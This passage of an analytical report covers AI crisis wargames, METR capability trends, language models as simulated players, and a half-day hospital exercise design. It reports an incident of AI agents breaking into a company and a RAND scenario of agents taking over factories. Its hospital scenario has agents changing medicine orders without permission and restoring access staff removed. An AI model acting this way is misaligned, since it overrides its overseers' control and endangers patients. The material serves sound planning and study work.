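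Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had also paused some of its riskier training. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to control the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved a new model after safety tests. According to the Associated Press, six companies then signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

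| In the exercise | In 2026 | Match? |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Insurgency: nobody knows at first who attacked | OpenAI identified its own agents a week after the attack ended | Yes |
| Players expect to need AI companies' help to understand the agents | The company that built the agents identified them | Yes |
| Agents spread around the world and take over factories | Agents broke into a company, and OpenAI moved to contain them | No |
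| Players want a back channel to China before any crisis | The United States announced a channel for AI incidents in September, after the attack | Partly |
| Intelligence Rising: companies stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work, though Anthropic had weakened its pledge to pause in February | Mixed |
| Cooperation usually requires intervention from the top | Two rivals promised to admit outside evaluators before the White House accord | Mixed |
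| Governments react late | The accord came more than two months after the attack | Yes |
| Races often split the world into blocs, and the losing side uses force | The United States and China agreed to hold talks | No, so far |

The score of three clear matches, three partial ones and two misses means very little, because somebody chose the rows after the events. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list twelve recurring patterns, which also include disputes over Taiwan, disruptive American elections and interruptions to the supply of chips, and a different selection would give a different score. If each of the twelve had a 30% chance of resembling something in the year's news by luck, independently of the others, someone looking for matches would find three or more about 75% of the time.

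Some of the matches were also easy to predict. Almost every serious cyberattack begins with uncertainty about who did it, so a team could have predicted that without knowing about AGI. A match is good evidence for an exercise only if people who had not taken part would have thought the event unlikely. The finding that the agents were responsible is a more surprising match, but RAND's scenario writers deserve the credit because the players learned it from the briefer. The briefer tells them after one week, which happens to match how long OpenAI took, but that shouldn't count as a success either.

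Apparent misses need the same careful reading. RAND never claimed that agents would take over factories, so the absence of a takeover does not count against the players. The games' warning about war between blocs covers many years and could still come true. Intelligence Rising's teams never delayed the most advanced AI because of immediate safety worries, but in 2026 a company held back a new model over safety. This counts against the game's finding but does not refute it, because the model was less powerful than the systems at the end of the game. The company's decision suggests that real executives, who answer to regulators, customers and staff, may be more cautious than people who play the role for an afternoon.

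RAND's question about how to attribute an attack holds up better than its answer, which the events partly changed. Smith and colleagues noted that tracing an attack quickly would depend on information from the owners and operators of the affected networks, and might need a partnership with AI companies. At Hugging Face, the most useful records belonged to the developer of the agents. A government that took the exercise seriously might therefore give higher priority to legally requiring developers to check their own systems after an attack than to building a new tracing laboratory, though the laboratory would be more useful against a developer that wanted to hide something.

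Organisers could produce much better evidence by recording players' predictions at the end of each exercise. For example, players might give a probability that, if AI agents attack a large company before the end of 2027, the agents' developer will identify them before any government does. The organisers would publish the question, the deadline and who will judge the answer. They should also put the same question to similar people who did not play. If the players' forecasts are no more accurate than the others' over a few dozen such questions, playing did not improve their ability to predict.

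## Running exercises on a technology that changes within months

An AI scenario can go out of date before its organisers finish their planned runs. The researchers who studied extreme sea-level rise, by contrast, could have used one scenario for years, because London's flood defences change little between workshops.

AI capabilities change fastest, but the companies, the laws and the participants' knowledge change too. In early November 2026, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) described Anthropic as preparing for its stock-market debut. Two weeks later, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) mentioned that the debut had taken place. A scenario in which the head of a privately owned AI company withdraws a model overnight would now have to account for shareholders. A scenario written in August 2026 would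 also omit the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September.

Changes in what participants know are harder to spot. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency spent time trying to work out who was behind the attack, but a new group might suspect AI within a minute because of the Hugging Face break-in. Their quick suspicion may show only that they had followed the news.

Findings about supplies and responsibilities should last longer, as they did when pandemic exercises simulated the wrong disease.

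### How fast capabilities are moving

The best-known measure of the trend is METR's time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model should complete successfully half the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. METR calculates it from more than a hundred software tasks.

METR first estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months. According to a forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, an update in early 2026 put the growth at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of four months.

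| Pace | Growth in 6 months | In 12 months | In 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every seven months | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6 times |
| Doubling every four months | 2.8 times | 8 times | 23 times |
| Tenfold a year | 3.2 times | 10 times | 32 times |

Suppose AI models succeed at two-hour software jobs half the time. If the length of job they can do at that success rate doubles every four months, it would reach 16 hours after a year and 45 hours, more than a working week, after 18 months.

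The pace of change in AI weakens RAND's assumption that technology in 12 to 18 months will be much as it is today unless the scenario specifies otherwise. RAND's scripts give the attacking agents new abilities, but players have to fill in whatever the scripts leave out. If they imagine next year's attackers against today's defenders, they may feel more helpless than real officials would, because the officials' engineers would also have better AI. Scripts should therefore specify what the defenders' AI can do.

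The assumption also changes meaning during a long series of games. RAND ran its societal warfare games from June 2025 to April 2026. A four-month doubling time means nearly sixfold growth over those ten months, so "much the same as today" meant different things to the first and last groups, even if the script stayed the same.

### What the trend leaves out

Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Tasks that took humans longer were hardly any more difficult for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily beyond that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means that an eightfold longer time horizon does not make a model eight times as capable, and that describing an AI in a scenario as "ten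 times better than today's" leaves the size of the advance unclear.

The horizons are also uncertain. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%, and that modelling assumptions affect the results more as AI models approach the limit of the test. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Organisers can therefore rely more on the trend than on any one model's figure. Even the trend could be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler could not test.

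A computer can mark most of the tasks. METR's November 2026 update added longer and more open-ended work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Deciding which ward to close in an emergency is probably more like designing a test than fixing a program, so a trend in software tasks is a weak guide to when AI could run a hospital.

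In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmarks suggest. The length of task that AI could complete with 80% reliability in OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. This comparison is a useful corrective, but it covers only a few months and would miss some of the progress if staff gave AI harder jobs as it improved.

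Other evidence from inside a company suggests the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae reports that the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. The estimate also depends on tasks that are easy to check. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* says that the models behind the acceleration are unreleased, so a scenario writer who knows only the public models is probably some months behind.

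Estimates like these age quickly too. The blogger Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones) that six weeks earlier Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A later document put it at about 1.7, and METR's figure was 1.9. All three are within METR's range, so the differences may be partly noise, but a script that quoted the first figure would already have looked dated.

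### Design features and their costs

Short sessions are the simplest way to keep up with the technology. At a four-month doubling time, the horizon grows by only about a quarter between the first and last of six two-hour sessions held over six weeks, compared with eightfold over a series that takes a year. Short sessions have less depth, because two hours give newcomers little time to get used to the situation and nobody has to deal with the consequences of an early choice for long.

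Organisers can also put the scenario's cause, the company, the AI's abilities and the government's legal powers on separate pages, so that when a law changes they replace only one page. But a new page can contradict the rest of the scenario. For example, it might let a minister disconnect a data centre at once, while the old second turn still opens with her waiting for a court. Three versions of each of the four pages would make 81 combinations, too many to test, so organisers should approve one set at a time.

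Frequent revision makes runs harder to compare. If support for a shutdown rises after a rewrite, the reason may be the new text or the months that have passed. Organisers can reduce this problem with a fixed core, keeping the opening event, the first decision and the private questions the same in every version, so that analysts compare only those over time. But any early mistake in the core stays there, and the core slowly becomes outdated.

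When organisers do have to change the core, they can run the old and new versions in the same weeks and randomly assign participants to them. Suppose average support with the old version was 50 out of 100 in spring and 58 in autumn, and support with the new version was 70 in autumn. About 8 points of the 20-point rise came with time and 12 with the new text. Running both versions doubles the number of sessions that autumn, and with only a few groups per version, the differences could be due to chance.

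Scenarios can be set at a capability level instead of a date. A scenario set in March 2028 looks wrong if AI develops faster or slower than the writer expected, but one that begins "when AI agents can run a hospital's bookings for a week without help" does not. Without a date, officials can't infer who is in government or which laws apply, so the script has to state both. The levels should describe familiar work at a reliability that people would accept. A 50% time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time, would mean little to hospital staff, because no hospital would let a system order medicines if it failed that often.

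Since the evidence supports more than one speed of progress, organisers should try several. A hospital might need a year to build a backup for its AI system. By then, AI would handle tasks about three times as long as it can now if that length doubles every seven months, or eight times as long if it doubles every four. If the backup would work in both cases, the hospital can go ahead without knowing which is right. Running a separate group for each speed doubles the number of sessions, though, and showing one group both speeds may make each seem more extreme. A simpler option is to ask in the debriefing whether the plan would still work if progress were faster.

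A dated list of assumptions shows organisers what to check. For each assumption, they record who last checked it, when, and what would change it. Keeping the list takes staff time, and important assumptions would be hard to find in a list of fifty, so it should include only those that could alter a decision.

Before the first run, organisers should also write a rule for when to retire the scenario. Without one, they may keep a scenario because it produces the reactions they want, or drop it because it doesn't. A strict rule can end a series just before it has enough runs for a comparison, but that is better than adding runs that no longer measure the same thing.

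### Language models as players

Each new version of a scenario needs testing, and language models are a quick way to do it. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) introduced Snow Globe, an early system in which models could take every part in a discussion-based game. For each simulated player, a model receives the story so far and a written persona, then generates a description of what that player would do. A model acting as the control team combines these responses into an account of what happens next. In one test, a simulated player finished a tabletop exercise about an AI incident in under a minute, whereas a small group of people might take twenty minutes or more.

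In another test, the simulated leaders of two countries disputed a province. Fighting broke out in 1 of 20 runs with two "doves", in 4 with one dove and one "hawk", and in 14 with two hawks. These results mostly show that the model followed its instructions, which told doves to avoid war at all costs and allowed hawks to start one, so they are weak evidence about how personality affects war.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 48 teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, with teams simulated by three OpenAI models. In the game, each team advised the American President during a crisis with China near Taiwan. For 16 of the 21 possible actions, there was no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The number was 10 for the newer GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. These results don't prove that the models matched the experts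 on those actions, because a study of this size could miss modest differences.

The simulated discussions were much worse than the choices. The players made short statements, rarely disagreed and kept up what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath did not significantly change the team's choices. Snow Globe's personas did make a difference, perhaps because they gave the model a goal, while a character trait leaves it to infer what such a person would do. Newer models may argue better, but finding out would require another comparison with people.

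Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 lost all its open-ended games against the other models but won 75% of those with a deadline, in which it escalated much further.

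League and Dawson replied in War on the Rocks that a game's objectives may drive escalation more than the model's disposition does. Their simulated players avoided war until one side received an explicit goal. Payne's results suggest both matter. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when the scenario included a deadline, which supports League and Dawson. But in one scenario about an alliance, two copies of GPT-5.2 never went beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini reached threats of all-out nuclear attack. League and Dawson also let players write their own moves, whereas Payne gave them a menu. League and Dawson admit they don't know which difference mattered.

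An organiser who asks one simulated minister one question learns little, even about the model playing the minister, because answers can vary both between models and each time the same model is asked. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios, in thousands of variations, to eight models and asked every question five times. In the scenarios about escalation, all five answers agreed for only 43% of the questions. The share of answers that chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for one model to 23% for another.

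### Language models as referees and analysts

AI referees can write updates that respond to players' actions. Wargaming Weekly's *What have I learnt from my first AI-adjudicated wargame* describes a zombie-outbreak game in which players received a new briefing and a page of headlines each turn. After the American player tied emergency funds to federal control, the next headlines reported turbulence over the plan. A human control team would struggle to write that much in a short break.

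Hogan and Brennen found that an AI referee sometimes invented plans that players had never stated. In an exercise about stakeholders' views, the referee could attribute a decision to a patient who never made it. A person should check each update against the players' written decisions, though this takes up some of the time the AI referee saves.

The US Naval War College tried AI tools for analysis in Global 21, a wargame with over 700 participants that ran for nine 20-hour days. Writing for CIMSEC, a maritime security centre, Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk report that analysts kept the tools' findings separate from their own and then compared the two. They conclude that the tools described the game well but were unreliable at judging what mattered. A tool might record that a ship sank but not that its loss left the fleet exposed three turns later.

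Part of the problem was the data, because adjudicators used different names for the same unit and the record of one decision could be split between slides, a spreadsheet and notes. Compton and colleagues recommend using one name for each unit and recording the time, reason and result of each decision in one place, along with who wrote the entry. Their findings apply only to the tools on their secure network, but this advice would help human analysts too. A small workshop can follow it with a one-page form.

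### Why simulated players cannot speak for stakeholders

Tests with simulated players can reveal gaps in the briefing, such as no mention of whether the telephones work. Organisers can confirm such a gap by reading the briefing, so it doesn't matter that no person noticed it. The tests can also reveal instructions with two meanings, an option so attractive that nobody would choose another, or a second turn that makes no sense after certain decisions. Organisers should use several models, repeat each test, and shuffle the order of any options.

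Organisers can only check a statement about what patients want by asking patients. A model can write a convincing speech for someone on dialysis, but it won't have the information that the last bus from her village leaves before the evening clinic closes. If simulated players also agree too readily, the exercise will miss the conflicts it was supposed to find.

League and Dawson reasonably argue that we should judge AI players against human players rather than against perfection. Human players have serious faults: students have played ministers, and advocates have played the companies they oppose. But even a poor sample of people gives evidence about those people, and the usual remedy is to recruit better players. Payne argues that simulations need to be calibrated against human reasoning. That would help, but a model that correctly predicted patients' views last year may fail after a real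 accident changes those views, and the next version of the model would need a new comparison.

Simulated answers could still be useful as predictions. Before a session, the organisers can have several models predict what patients will request, and seal the answers until afterwards. Requests that no model predicted deserve particular attention, since the organisers would have missed them without real patients.

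### A half-day exercise for hospital managers and patients

Suppose AI agents manage beds, order medicines and book operations in most of a region's hospitals. The organisers want to know when a hospital should disconnect the agents, and what staff and patients would then need. They choose these questions because a hospital can act on the answers and the questions concern needs and values rather than forecasts.

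Each session has six managers and six patients or carers. The managers run beds, nursing, pharmacy, computer systems, the emergency department and legal affairs, and they play their own roles because they know what their departments can do. The patients and carers include people on dialysis, people who use insulin and the parent of a chronically ill child, chosen because a failure would hurt them early. They speak as themselves because the organisers want their own views. The facilitators come from outside the hospital so that patients can criticise the people who run their care. The organisers pay the patients so that they can afford to attend, and the invitation warns that the story includes deaths so that they can give informed consent.

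The organisers hold one session at each of six hospitals over six weeks. If a fifth of such groups would raise a particular need, six sessions give a 74% chance of hearing it at least once. Six weeks is also short enough to use the same version of the scenario throughout.

| Time | What happens | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | First private questionnaire | Records views before the organisers influence them |
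| 9:10 | Briefing and questions | Gives everyone the same situation |
| 9:30 | Second private questionnaire | Separates the effect of the briefing from that of the discussion |
| 9:35 | First turn, with managers and patients in separate rooms | Lets patients form a view before they hear the managers |
| 10:20 | Break | Gives the facilitators time to choose the right update |
| 10:40 | Second turn, everyone together | Makes each side answer the other's objections |
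| 11:40 | Third private questionnaire | Records views before the debriefing changes them |
| 11:45 | Break | Separates the story from the discussion of it |
| 11:55 | Debriefing | Turns reactions into things the hospital can check |
| 12:35 | Criticism of the exercise, and what happens next | Finds weak parts of the scenario and tells people who will respond |
| 13:00 | Lunch | Lets people talk informally before they leave |

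The scenario opens at six on a winter morning, when the beds are full and disconnecting anything will disrupt care. AI agents at 200 hospitals have been changing medicine orders without permission, and 30 patients elsewhere in the country have died. At one hospital, staff removed the agents' access twice and the agents restored it. The supplier cannot explain why. The organisers leave the cause open because they want a plan that doesn't depend on it. The briefing describes what the agents can do instead of specifying a year. They can do two days of administrative work without help, and staff normally check one result in twenty.

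In the first turn, the managers must either switch off the hospital's network and work on paper, or leave the agents running while staff check every medicine order. Both options are defensible. The patients discuss what they would accept and what they would want to be told.

The *second turn* takes place three days later, and the organisers have written two versions of it. If the managers switched off the network, the hospital has cancelled operations and two dialysis patients have missed treatment. If they left the agents running or could not decide, the staff are exhausted and a wrong dose has reached a patient. The managers' choice determines the version because managers would make the decision in reality, and patients would have to live with it. In both versions, the supplier offers a repair, and the whole group must agree on the conditions for trusting the agents again. Asking the same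 question in both versions lets analysts compare all six sessions. Writing the versions in advance also gives the organisers time to check them, which they would not have with an AI referee.

In the *private questionnaires*, participants say how likely such a failure is within two years, whether the hospital should disconnect agents that act against instructions, and whether it could run safely for three days without them. There is also a blank space for what they would need most. The form takes about five minutes, and participants fill it in again six weeks later to show which changes last.

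In the debriefing, patients speak first because managers are more used to meetings. Each person names one thing the hospital could check within a month, so the group has something practical to do after a grim story. The facilitator then asks whether the group's plan would still work if the agents could do two weeks of work between checks instead of two days. This tests the plan against faster progress without another session.

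For the analysis, notetakers write each need on its own line, with the time, the reason, and whether a manager or a patient raised it. Two people independently sort the lines into themes. They open a language model's list only after finishing their own, and add an item from it only if they can trace it to a line in the notes. Before reporting a gap, someone checks that it exists, for instance by asking the pharmacy whether it stocks paper medicine charts. The report presents managers' and patients' needs separately and counts sessions rather than people, because members of a group influence one another.

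Under the *update rule*, the organisers check a list of assumptions on the day they approve the script and every three months after that. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 70% between checks.

| Assumption | Who checks it | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can do two days of administrative work without help | The hospital's computer manager | Records of what the agents now do unsupervised |
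| One supplier serves most hospitals in the region | The purchasing office | A merger or a new contract |
| A hospital may disconnect the agents without permission | The hospital's lawyer | A new law or contract |
| Few participants have lived through a similar failure | The organisers, from the first questionnaire | A real incident at a hospital |

If an assumption fails, the organisers replace the affected page and give the scenario a new version number, so analysts know which sessions they can pool. The opening event, the two decisions and the questionnaires stay the same for a year so that sessions can be compared. The organisers retire the scenario early if agents at a real hospital do something similar, because participants would be remembering the news instead of reasoning from the briefing. They also retire it if specialists at two hospitals independently say that a step the decision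 depends on could not happen. They wait for a second objection because the first might be a misunderstanding or a local peculiarity.
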